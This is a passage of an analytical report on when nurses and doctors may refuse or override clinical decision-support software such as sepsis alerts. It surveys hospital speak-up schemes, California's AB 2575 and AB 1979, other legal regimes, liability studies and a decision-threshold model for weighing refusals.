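The Michigan example does not directly support giving nurses more authority over software, because the nurse there was enforcing the protocol against an expert, while a nurse who refuses a sepsis alert is defying the protocol. In Henderson, the charge nurse who told Hart to give the fluids most resembled the Michigan nurse.

The Michigan nurse didn't need to make a difficult medical judgment, because anyone in the room can see whether a doctor has put on a gown. Nearly every stop will therefore be correct, and it delays the procedure by only a minute or so while the doctor puts on the gown. A nurse who refuses fluids has to judge that this patient is an exception to a rule that suits most patients, and if the nurse is wrong, the patient goes without treatment for sepsis. Michigan's exception for emergencies weakens the comparison further, since a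 sepsis alert usually signals an emergency.

If anything, the programme supports the case for using software to restrain clinicians. Software that blocks a tenfold overdose, like the nurse with the checklist, holds experts to a rule they already accept but sometimes forget.

Hospital leaders decided in advance that the nurse could stop the procedure, so a nurse who did so was following policy rather than starting a conflict with a senior colleague. Hart had no such policy to support him. A hospital could write one for refusals too, but it would have to allow for refusals being mistaken much more often than nurses' decisions to stop.

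### Stopping the line in Seattle

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle borrowed its method from Toyota's car factories, where any worker who saw a defect could pull a cord, called an andon, to get help and, if necessary, stop the production line. Virginia Mason Institute's *How Can Andons Improve Patient Safety?* explains that pulling the cord kept the defect from reaching a customer and started work on preventing the next one.

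Under a patient safety alert system, a hospital employee who sees something that could harm a patient must stop it and report it by phone or online, which starts an investigation. Relias Media's *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* stresses that employees are required, not just allowed, to do this. The requirement may make it easier to speak up, because a nurse can tell an annoyed surgeon that the rules require it.

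Executives worried that staff would use the power too much. In Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, Cathie Furman, who ran quality and compliance, recalled a fear that "we would never get the line started again." Gary Kaplan, the chief executive, insisted on going ahead. He also wanted an executive, rather than a supervisor, to respond to each alert, and asked everyone on the executive committee to promise to drop what they were doing when an alert came in.

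Virginia Mason kept running even though its staff filed safety alerts often. They filed the 50,000th in September 2014, and by the end of that year they were averaging a record 879 a month, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. That is about 29 a day, so executives can't have rushed to every one, and many alerts must have been reports of a problem rather than a halt to treatment. *Washington Health System Scores High in Safety and Quality* describes a 2004 case in which staff injected a patient with a cleaning solution instead of the dye used for scans, because the syringes had no labels. The patient died. The alert came too late to help, but it led the hospital to change its procedures and publish what it had found.

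The number of alerts shows that staff were willing to report problems, which is an achievement, but not that patients were safer. The hospital wanted to raise the number to 1,000 a month. Virginia Mason Institute's *Is It Possible to Fix Broken Systems and Processes?* also reports that liability claims fell after the system began. But the institute teaches Virginia Mason's methods to other hospitals, and a fall in claims at one hospital could have many causes.

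### Saying it twice

The two-challenge rule gives staff a script for a disagreement. It comes from aviation, where a co-pilot who gets no proper response to two warnings may take over the controls. Hospitals teach a milder version in TeamSTEPPS, a training programme that the US government developed for healthcare teams:

1. A member of staff who sees a danger states the concern to the person in charge.
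2. If that person ignores it, the member of staff states it again, perhaps with the reason or in different words.
3. The person in charge has to acknowledge the concern.
4. If the danger remains, the member of staff takes it to a supervisor or another senior clinician.

Many hospitals also teach set phrases of increasing urgency, from "I'm concerned" to "this is a safety issue". Everyone on the team learns them, so a surgeon who hears the last one should recognise it as a request to stop.

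Under the two-challenge rule, Hart would have repeated his reason to the charge nurse and then called a physician himself, so the woman's treatment wouldn't have depended on who was nearby. The rule would have helped Levitt less, because Levitt never made a first challenge.

Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up and others to no workshop, then watched both groups in simulated operations where a colleague was about to do something unwise. Those who attended the workshop spoke up no more than the others. This suggests that staff hold back for reasons other than not knowing what to say, though the anaesthetists were already senior and training might help junior nurses more.

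### Calling for help on worry alone

In many hospitals, a worried nurse can phone the rapid response team without first asking the patient's own doctor, and doesn't need an abnormal reading to justify the call. The team comes to the bedside within minutes, examines the patient, and then starts treatment, moves the patient to intensive care or leaves advice for the ward.

These teams address a problem seen at the Mayo Clinic, where nurses' worry was usually well founded but the clinician they called often didn't come. It is less clear whether the teams save lives. Ken Hillman and colleagues (2005) ran the largest early trial, in 23 Australian hospitals. Staff worry was one of the official reasons for a call. Hospitals that introduced a team made many more emergency calls than the others, but they did not have significantly fewer cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to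 intensive care. Staff often failed to call even when a patient's vital signs met the criteria, so many of them weren't using the power that the trial was testing.

### Martha's Rule

England has extended the same right to patients and families. Martha Mills was 13 when she injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. She developed sepsis in hospital, and her parents repeatedly told staff that she was getting worse. She died in 2021. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

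Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients and relatives who think nobody is responding to a decline can phone an advertised number for a rapid review. Staff can also ask for a review at any time. A different team does the review, so the doctor whose plan they doubt doesn't decide whether the doubt is reasonable.

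NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, covering September 2024 to March 2026.

| Who called | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to what NHS England counts as a transfer of care and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. Together, these make up about 19% of calls of every kind. Only 200 of the 574 transfers were clearly moves to an intensive care or high-dependency unit, and another 203 were referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward, so officials' description of the transfers as potentially life-saving is generous.

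A tool that is right 19% of the time can still be useful, because a mistaken call leads only to a visit from the team. Many of the other calls were useful too. In 3,340 of them, the caller raised a clinical problem such as a late drug or a delayed test.

The figures also allow a rough comparison between people's worry and early warning scores. From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review. Reviews still led to a transfer or a change in treatment in 1,248 of those 1,816 cases.

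The 81% figure is partly a result of how the scheme works, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people notice what scores miss. People call when they think nobody is responding. A patient with a high score is probably getting attention already, so callers will mostly be worried about patients with low scores. The data also don't include patients who had a low score and no call, and they can't show how many changes in treatment would have happened a few hours later anyway. NHS England warns against using the figures to compare ways of raising the alarm. Still, the figures do show that a low score is a bad reason to turn a worried caller away.

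Use of the scheme is still growing. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls by the end of July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month. A pilot at seven hospital trusts produced 69 calls and needed no extra clinical staff, and the health service now plans to extend the rule to every emergency department by March 2028. A three-year national evaluation began in July.

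The July record averages fewer than eight calls per site across about 220 hospital sites, though some hospitals may get many more. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse whose hospital has run a similar service for six years writes that the service used to get five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with real worries about a patient. As the rule has become well known, more people have called with complaints or questions about waiting times, and the nurses who answer also have very sick patients to see.

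Staff made only 156 calls to the number in March 2026, fewer than one per site. They may usually be able to get help in other ways, or they may be afraid to go over a doctor's head. Martha's parents take the second view, saying in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) that staff calls are clear evidence that hierarchy and "some doctors' resistance to being challenged affect hospital care every day". The calls do show that some staff couldn't get a response through the usual route, but not how many others kept quiet.

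### Which features matter

These arrangements share several features: staff know what to say or which number to call, someone has to respond, nobody is punished for a mistaken call, and there is usually a record. No hospital seems to have tested these features separately, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Advertising a phone number seems to get people to call, since calls rose in both Australia and England after hospitals provided one. There is less evidence that a script helps, since the workshop did little for the anaesthetists. The obedience experiments suggest that having a colleague to consult could make a large difference, and a hospital can provide one simply by telling nurses whom to ring when everyone on the ward is busy.

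The case for a guaranteed responder is mostly common sense, since a call that nobody answers can't help the patient. But Hillman's trial suggests that a good team doesn't automatically improve results. In a dispute over software, the responder also needs new information. A doctor who opens the same record may just repeat its red flag, whereas one who goes to the bedside can look at the catheter.

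Freedom from punishment is harder to test, because the figures don't count staff who were too afraid to call. The scheme in England would make little sense if staff could be punished for calling, since 40% of their calls turn out not to be about acute deterioration. Melissa Beebe's case showed that a lenient policy does little for staff who doubt the hospital will follow it. They need to have seen the hospital follow it, and some nurses also want legal protection from retaliation.

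Hospitals can learn whether staff are using a power well only by keeping records, though a record doesn't protect the patient being treated at the time. Because hospitals in England log every staff call and its outcome, they can report that 60% of the calls were about real deterioration. Hospitals could do the same when a nurse refuses care that software has called for, and they would need to log what happened to the patient as well as whether the reviewer agreed.

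Rapid response and Martha's Rule mostly help people who think a patient needs more care, whereas a nurse who rejects a sepsis alert often wants to do less. Calling the same number would still be useful, because a second clinician could examine the patient within minutes. But treatment would have to wait until the second clinician arrived, and in sepsis the delay could harm the patient. A hospital that extends such a scheme to refusals therefore needs a faster response than one that only answers calls for more care.

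## What law, contracts and courts do for a clinician who refuses

A nurse who doubts that a hospital will honour its own lenient policy may want protection that managers can't withdraw. Lawmakers and unions have tried to provide it through statutes and contracts. If a patient is harmed, clinicians may also have to defend in court their decision to follow or reject the software's advice.

### California's AB 2575

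Liz Ortega, who chairs the California Assembly's labour committee, introduced AB 2575 in February 2026. The California Nurses Association and the state's federation of labour unions sponsored it. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Ortega said that employers expect healthcare workers to follow the software. She said this puts workers in "a double bind" because they get the blame if they follow it and it is wrong, and they risk retaliation if they override it.

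The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), declared that workers giving direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgment. It barred employers from retaliating against them "based solely on" their overriding clinical decision support software or relying on it. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law.

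The other half of the bill concerned lawsuits. In injury law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between someone's mistake and the harm, so the person who made the mistake owes nothing. Suppose software recommends a tenfold overdose and a nurse gives it. The software company might argue that the nurse's failure to stop the dose was a superseding cause. AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software, including hospitals, from making that argument. They could still have argued that the nurse was partly at fault. If a jury had agreed, the company would still have been responsible for at least its own share.

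AB 2575's ban might have changed fewer verdicts than its sponsors hoped, because courts generally don't treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, and it is very foreseeable that a busy nurse will accept a wrong recommendation. But California already forbids defendants to argue that AI caused the harm autonomously, which gives companies more reason to blame the clinician. AB 2575 would have limited that argument.

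The liability clause also has better evidence behind it than the right to override. An Assembly Health Committee analysis of the bill, published by CalMatters, cites a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed lung and heart conditions from X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI, 76% to 78% with a good AI model, and 62% with a systematically biased one. Clinicians who don't notice that advice is bad won't use a right to override it, so it matters who is liable when they miss it.

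### What hospitals and doctors objected to

A coalition that included the California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association and Kaiser Permanente opposed AB 2575. In a letter to state senators, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (California Hospital Association, 2026), the coalition objected that health workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override software "without review or supervision". It also warned that a hospital could face liability for responding to a clinician's error with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians judge a colleague's work.

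The final text doesn't support the first objection. A hospital could still have sent a second clinician to review an override, and could have disciplined a nurse who fell below the standard of care, meaning the care a competent clinician would give. Workers still had to stay within their scope of practice and follow the hospital's written policies. The hospital association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* omits these exceptions when it describes the bill as prohibiting action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed".

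The second objection is stronger. The Labor Commissioner could have ordered temporary relief while investigating a complaint, so a hospital might have had to let a nurse it considered dangerous keep working for months. Even a hospital that expected to win might have avoided disciplining anyone who had recently overridden an alert.

Ortega accepted many changes to the bill. The table compares the April version with the one that reached the governor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) sets out the April version.

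| | Version of 9 April | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Any hardware or software used for medical or nursing care in a health facility | AI that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or timing of care |
| Replacing workers' judgment with technology | Prohibited | Not mentioned |
| Information about the software | Detailed notice to staff and affected patients, including staff's right to override | None required |
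| Retaliation | Prohibited for an override the worker judged appropriate, or for following approved technology | Prohibited if based "solely" on an override or on reliance |
| Companies' precautions | Not mentioned | Admissible as evidence in their defence |

Some of the narrowing was sensible. Technology companies pointed out that radiologists had long used software to screen images, which arguably replaces part of their judgment. Sarah Rahman, a doctor who oversees information systems at Highland Hospital in Oakland, supported the bill's intent but told Capitol Weekly that treating low-risk and high-risk tools alike could create too much paperwork.

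The loss of the disclosure rules was more serious. In May, the California Nurses Association's fact sheet, *A.B. 2575* (2026), still listed rules for informing workers first among the bill's protections. The June version, in LegiScan's *Health care services* (2026), replaced the automatic notice with information that staff could request, and by the end of August the bill no longer included that either. Cost may have been a reason, since the public health department had estimated that its part of the bill would require $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year. The remaining bill would have protected nurses who overrode software but given them no new right to learn how it worked or how often it was wrong.

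The word "solely" also weakened the protection. Nurses make many small mistakes, so a hospital that wanted to punish an override could look for one, such as a late chart entry, to cite as a second reason. The commissioner could have investigated whether that reason was a pretext, but pretext is hard to prove.

Even if the bill had applied in Nevada, it might not have covered Adam Hart. Hart accepted that his patient could have sepsis and refused only the fluids, so the hospital could argue that he had defied a treatment protocol, not the software. The bill let workers disobey a policy that required them to defer to the software's output. That seems to include a rule to give fluids whenever the software flags sepsis, but not a rule to give fluids to every patient with sepsis. The bill also covered only AI, defined as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output, so a simple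 alarm that goes off when temperature and heart rate pass fixed limits might not have counted.

### Why the governor vetoed it

The Assembly approved the final version by 51 votes to 16 on 31 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom objected in his veto message to making the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are beyond that office's expertise. He did not discuss the liability clause in the message.

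The bill's drafters had tried to deal with this problem. The final text required the commissioner to decide only why the employer had acted, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. A ruling would not have settled a malpractice case or licensing dispute.

In practice those questions are hard to separate. Suppose a nurse rejects a sepsis alert, the patient gets much worse, and the hospital fires the nurse for a poor assessment. The nurse complains that the override was the real reason. To judge whether the hospital is being honest, an investigator needs some idea of how poor the assessment was. Newsom's concern was reasonable, but it is a better argument for giving the commissioner a clinical adviser than for leaving the nurse without protection. It also doesn't count against the liability clause, which courts would have applied.

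National Nurses United responded that the veto gives hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI, according to Targeted News Service. That overstates the veto's effect, because California already forbids health facilities to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care. The law presumes that punishment within 120 days of a complaint is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. It therefore gives some protection to a nurse who reports a bad alert, but it is less certain to protect one who ignores the alert without making a complaint.

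Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that labour leaders had pressed for, but that the two he vetoed would have protected health workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state labour federation, welcomed the result but said there was still work to do on human oversight of AI in healthcare.

### The bill he signed

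Newsom signed AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association also sponsored. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent professional judgment when decision support software informs care. It bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals and brings health chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law.

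Lawmakers had softened this bill too. In April, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recast its original ban on AI "replacement". The resulting text, summarised in the California State Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), required facilities to "ensure" that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. The duty to take reasonable steps is easier to meet than that requirement. A hospital might satisfy it with a training module and a written policy, even if nurses had no time to question an alert.

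AB 1979 places a duty on the hospital, whereas AB 2575 would have given individual workers their own legal claim. An August analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes penalties in the bill for health facilities, clinics and physicians. If regulators enforce it well, AB 1979 could help more clinicians than a complaint procedure, since most nurses will never file a complaint. But under AB 1979, Melissa Beebe, who drew a patient's blood because she feared discipline, would still have had to trust her hospital not to punish her for refusing.

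### Asking other nurses to judge in Texas

Texas has a procedure called safe harbour that avoids the problem Newsom raised. It is older than today's medical AI and applies to any instruction, whether or not software prompted it. It works in steps:

1. A nurse who believes that an instruction would violate the duty to a patient says so at the time and puts a request for review in writing.
2. The nurse can then usually carry out the instruction without risking a sanction from the state nursing board.
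3. A committee of nurses decides, normally within two weeks, whether the instruction violated the nurse's duty.
4. The employer may not punish the nurse for making the request in good faith.

The medical staff or medical director decides disputes about whether a doctor's order was medically reasonable. Texas law separately protects nurses who refuse outright, but only in narrower circumstances, such as when obeying would break the state's nursing rules.

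In Texas, Beebe could have requested safe harbour before drawing the blood. Her objection would have gone on record, and people who understood leukemia and sepsis would have reviewed it. But her patient would still have had the blood test. Safe harbour mainly protects the nurse, and a committee that meets two weeks later can't help a patient who needs a decision within the hour. Safe harbour works best for finding bad protocols, because a hospital would know where to look if several nurses made the same complaint.

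### A power to override without protection for using it

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general power to refuse. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse the output" and can stop the system safely. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must ensure its overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. A European hospital that installed a sepsis system nobody could override would have a legal problem if the system counted as high-risk.

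These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage of patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Article 14 also has no provision on retaliation, so a nurse could lose their job for pressing a working stop button unless national employment law prevents that.

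Under the definition of meaningful review in Utah's November draft, a hospital that gave its reviewers too many outputs could no longer classify the system as clinician-controlled. This gives the hospital a reason to provide better conditions for refusing, but the definition doesn't give an individual clinician anything to enforce.

US medical device regulation also relies on clinicians. Federal law exempts some decision support software if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on this exemption. It now generally doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

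The exemption gives companies a reason to explain their software's advice, which helps a clinician who wants to challenge it. But it also substitutes the clinician's review for the regulator's. The experiments on explanations and citations described earlier suggest the substitution is risky, because clinicians often accepted wrong answers that came with plausible support.

### When an insurer's software says no

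Insurers also use software to decide whether to pay for care. In California, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, after considering the patient's own history and the treating clinician's recommendation. Software may still approve a request by itself.

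The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, which stops software from denying care to patients, and opposed AB 2575, which would have protected workers who overrode software. The two positions are compatible, because SB 1120 gives the decision to doctors, while AB 2575 would have protected nurses and other workers who acted without a doctor's approval.

The insurance rule is easier to justify because its default is fairly safe. A wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can deprive a patient of necessary treatment. At the bedside, neither giving nor withholding treatment is always safe. Withholding fluids protects a patient whose kidneys have failed but endangers most patients with sepsis.

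A required human decision can also become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120's requirement to consider the individual patient would be hard to meet at that speed, but a regulator would have to inspect the insurer's records to find out whether it had been met.

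### What a union contract can add

Nurses can also bargain for protection. In January 2026 nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at three New York City hospital systems, including Montefiore in the Bronx. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, said the agreements it reached in February included safeguards on AI.

The ordinary terms of a union contract may matter as much as any clause about AI. Most American union contracts let an employer discipline workers only for just cause. A worker who objects can take the case to an independent arbitrator, and the employer then has to show that the punishment was fair. Under AB 2575, the employer would have faced a penalty only if the nurse's override was the sole reason for the punishment, a harder test for the nurse to meet.

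Arbitrators generally expect workers to obey an instruction first and complain later, unless obeying would be illegal or would endanger someone's health or safety. A nurse who refuses in order to protect a patient may fit that exception, but won't know until the arbitrator rules. A hospital and union could remove much of the doubt by agreeing that a nurse may delay care prompted by software until a physician has examined the patient. The agreement would also give the physician a reason to come quickly.

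Contracts can suit a particular hospital better than a statute can, as when managers at Keck Medicine gave nurses the final say over nursing hours. But most American nurses don't belong to a union, and a contract at one hospital doesn't cover nurses at another.

### Following the advice and rejecting it

Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from ordinary malpractice law. A patient who sues usually has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies these requirements to a doctor who gets a recommendation from software.

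| Software recommends | The advice is | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Right | Good outcome, not liable | Injury, liable |
| Usual care | Wrong | Injury, not liable | Good outcome, not liable |
| Unusual care | Right | Good outcome, not liable | Injury, not liable |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Injury, liable | Good outcome, not liable |

In the four cases with an injury, the doctor is liable only after departing from usual care, and the software's advice makes no difference. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid lawsuits will therefore follow the software when it recommends usual care and ignore it otherwise. That would waste much of the benefit of software that is better than doctors, because it would help most when it recommends something they would not have thought of. Price and his co-authors expected the law to shift as AI use becomes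 normal practice. A doctor might then be liable for ignoring it.

The top row is the risky one for a clinician who refuses. Fluids are usual care for sepsis with low blood pressure, so if Hart's patient had died without them, her family's lawyer could have begun by citing the protocol. But the standard of care depends on what a competent clinician would do for that patient, and an expert witness could have explained why dialysis changes the appropriate treatment. Writing down a specific reason at the time would help in court as well as at the bedside.

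Nurses employed by a hospital rarely face the financial risk alone, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. They have more reason to fear for their jobs and licences, so rules on retaliation and licensing protect them more than rules on liability do.

### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Jurors may not judge doctors the way legal scholars think they should. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose patient had come to harm. An AI system had recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor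 no similar protection. People therefore seemed to give some weight to the AI's advice itself, which would make following unusual advice less risky for the doctor than the table suggests.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to refusal in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

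| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, and a stated share of its flags are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse when the AI system's reading contradicted theirs, and got little protection when it matched. A radiologist worried about lawsuits would therefore have a strong reason to accept every AI flag, and patients would get more needless scans and biopsies.

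Participants were more forgiving of the missed bleed when they knew how often the AI raised false alarms, though this made much less difference for cancer. A hospital that measures its software's positive predictive value could therefore be collecting evidence that protects its clinicians. If the software is nearly always right, the same evidence will reasonably count against a clinician who ignored the software.

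Participants read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. Real trials might reduce these effects, but they have a bias that the experiments can't remove, because juries hear about the refusals that failed, unlike the press, which may hear mostly about those that succeeded. In the invented emergency department described at the start, the software raises 135 alarms, of which 95 are false. Suppose clinicians dismiss 80 alarms, 76 of them false and 4 correct. The clinicians are right 95% of the time, but only the 4 patients whose correct alarms were dismissed have any reason to sue.

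### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, the front section that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving control to the pilots, who made serious mistakes. Much of the public discussion was about those mistakes, but Elish paid more attention to how automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand, which they then had to do in an emergency.

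A nurse who approves a software-generated order may be in a similar position. The hospital chose the software, the company set its threshold, and managers decided how many patients the nurse would have, but the nurse's name is on the record. AB 2575's liability clause would have prevented hospitals and companies from using the nurse's approval to escape responsibility, although they could still have asked a jury to assign the nurse part of the blame.

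Blaming the nearest person is sometimes fair. A doctor who ignores an obvious overdose has made a mistake, and a rule that always excused clinicians would remove one reason to be careful. Elish's argument is strongest when the person blamed lacked the time, information or authority to prevent the harm. Courts could consider whether the hospital had provided these, as well as what the clinician did.

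Lawmakers often require a human in the loop without deciding what that person is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several purposes, including correcting errors, slowing a process down, protecting people's dignity and giving the law someone to hold responsible. These purposes call for different arrangements, since a person can take responsibility just by signing but needs time and good information to correct errors. If a hospital gives a doctor far more outputs than there is time to review, the doctor can be blamed for errors but will catch few of them.

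## When a refusal should prevail

A hospital has to decide whether to accept a clinician's refusal before anyone knows what will happen to the patient. Unlike a court reviewing the refusal afterwards, it can only estimate how likely the clinician is to be right and how much harm it would do to wrongly accept or wrongly override the refusal.

### How likely the refusal is to be right

The estimate needs three numbers:

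- *e*, the chance that the software's recommendation is wrong
- *d*, the chance that the clinician refuses a wrong recommendation
- *f*, the chance that the clinician refuses a right one

They combine in the same way as in the earlier formula for overrides:

P(wrong | refusal) = *ed* ÷ [*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

Suppose a nurse refuses 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 recommendations will include 100 wrong ones, of which the nurse refuses 60, and 900 right ones, of which the nurse refuses 45. So 57% of the refusals are correct. If a better version of the software is wrong only 1% of the time, the nurse will refuse 6 wrong recommendations and about 50 right ones, and only 11% of the refusals will be correct, even though the nurse is no worse at the job.

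A refusal multiplies the odds that the recommendation is wrong by *d* ÷ *f*, which is 12 here. That is strong evidence, but if the odds start at 1 to 99, they rise only to 12 to 99.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied German breast screening sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software, from a company that employed some of the researchers, tagged examinations as normal if it rated them clearly unsuspicious. Radiologists could still send these to a conference, where colleagues decided whether to call the woman back for tests. Where at least one of the two radiologists used the software, 8,032 of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal went to a conference, and 20 of those women, about 1 in 400, turned out to have cancer.

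### What each mistake would cost

A refusal that is probably mistaken can still be worth making if the opposite mistake would be much worse. Let *A* be the harm of carrying out a wrong recommendation, *W* the harm of withholding a right one, and *P* the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Carrying it out has an expected harm of *P* × *A*, and refusing it has an expected harm of (1 − *P*) × *W*. Refusing therefore does less harm when

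*P* > *W* ÷ (*A* + *W*)

If *A* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%. The nurse's refusal should then prevail even against the better software, because 11% is just above the threshold.

By the same rule, the German radiologists' disagreements were worthwhile only if missing a cancer is about 400 times as bad as holding a needless conference. That isn't absurd, because about three quarters of the conferences ended without calling the woman back. But 1,905 women had to return for tests. Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less reading and called back 15% fewer women than in ordinary screening. They would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary screening, compared with 17.6% more when they read everything.

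The cost rule adapts one that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* explains that they asked at what probability of disease treating a patient is as good as not treating them. Doctors often apply such a threshold without calculating it. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

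Sepsis is difficult because withholding treatment can also kill. The table applies the rule to the same nurse at three ratios of harm.

| | Threshold | Software wrong 10% of the time (refusal 57% likely to be right) | Software wrong 1% of the time (refusal 11% likely to be right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* is nine times *W* | 10% | Refuse | Refuse, narrowly |
| *A* equals *W* | 50% | Refuse, narrowly | Carry out |
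| *W* is three times *A* | 75% | Carry out | Carry out |

The bottom row is probably the most accurate for most patients with sepsis and low blood pressure. If the only choices are to treat or not, a nurse's refusal should not prevail in that row, even when the nurse is more likely than not to be right.

Clinicians who refuse one treatment usually have another in mind, which lowers *W*. The physician in Henderson gave the woman dopamine instead of fluids, so the relevant comparison was between two treatments. *W* would have been much higher if Adam Hart's refusal had left her untreated.

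Hospitals have no agreed way to measure *A* and *W*. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers have repeatedly tried to quantify treatment thresholds without settling on a method. It adds that the threshold also depends on how the patient and the clinician weigh the risks. The formula is still useful with rough numbers, because people who disagree about a refusal can find out whether they differ on the chance of an error or on how bad it would be.

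### Paying for a second opinion

A clinician can also pause and ask someone else. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer later added a similar choice, testing, to their model. If the disease is very unlikely, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is very likely, the doctor should treat at once. Testing is worthwhile only when the probability is between these two levels, because only then could the result change the decision.

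In the example of the nurse whose refusal is 11% likely to be right, *A* is nine times *W*. If *W* counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is nearly the same for carrying out the recommendation (0.97) as for refusing it (0.89). If a doctor can examine the patient and will choose correctly 80% of the time, whichever side is right, the expected harm from the doctor's mistakes is only 0.37, but the patient may also suffer from the delay. Assuming that waiting harms only patients who needed the treatment, it is worthwhile if the delay does less than about 58% of the harm of never treating them, and a ten-minute wait will rarely do that much.

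The limit is much tighter for sepsis. If *W* is three times *A* and the refusal is 57% likely to be right, the delay must do less than about 16% of the harm of withholding treatment altogether. A hospital could reasonably let a nurse hold the fluids until a doctor arrives if that usually happens within ten minutes, but probably not if it takes two hours. The nurse might also be able to give a small amount of fluid in the meantime, which makes waiting safer whether or not the refusal is right.

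Delaying Pablo Garcia's antibiotic would have done almost no harm, so any real doubt about the 39 tablets was enough to justify a pause.

### Patients like this one

If the software makes more mistakes with some groups of patients than with others, *e* should be the error rate for the patient's group, not the overall rate. Suppose software recommends a large volume of fluid for 1,000 patients and is wrong about 10 of them. Twenty of the patients are on dialysis, and 6 of the 10 errors are in that group. The error rate is 1% overall, but 30% for dialysis patients and 0.4% for everyone else. If the nurse still refuses 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones in both groups, a refusal is about 84% likely to be right for a dialysis patient and 5% for anyone else. Using the overall rate would give 11% for both.

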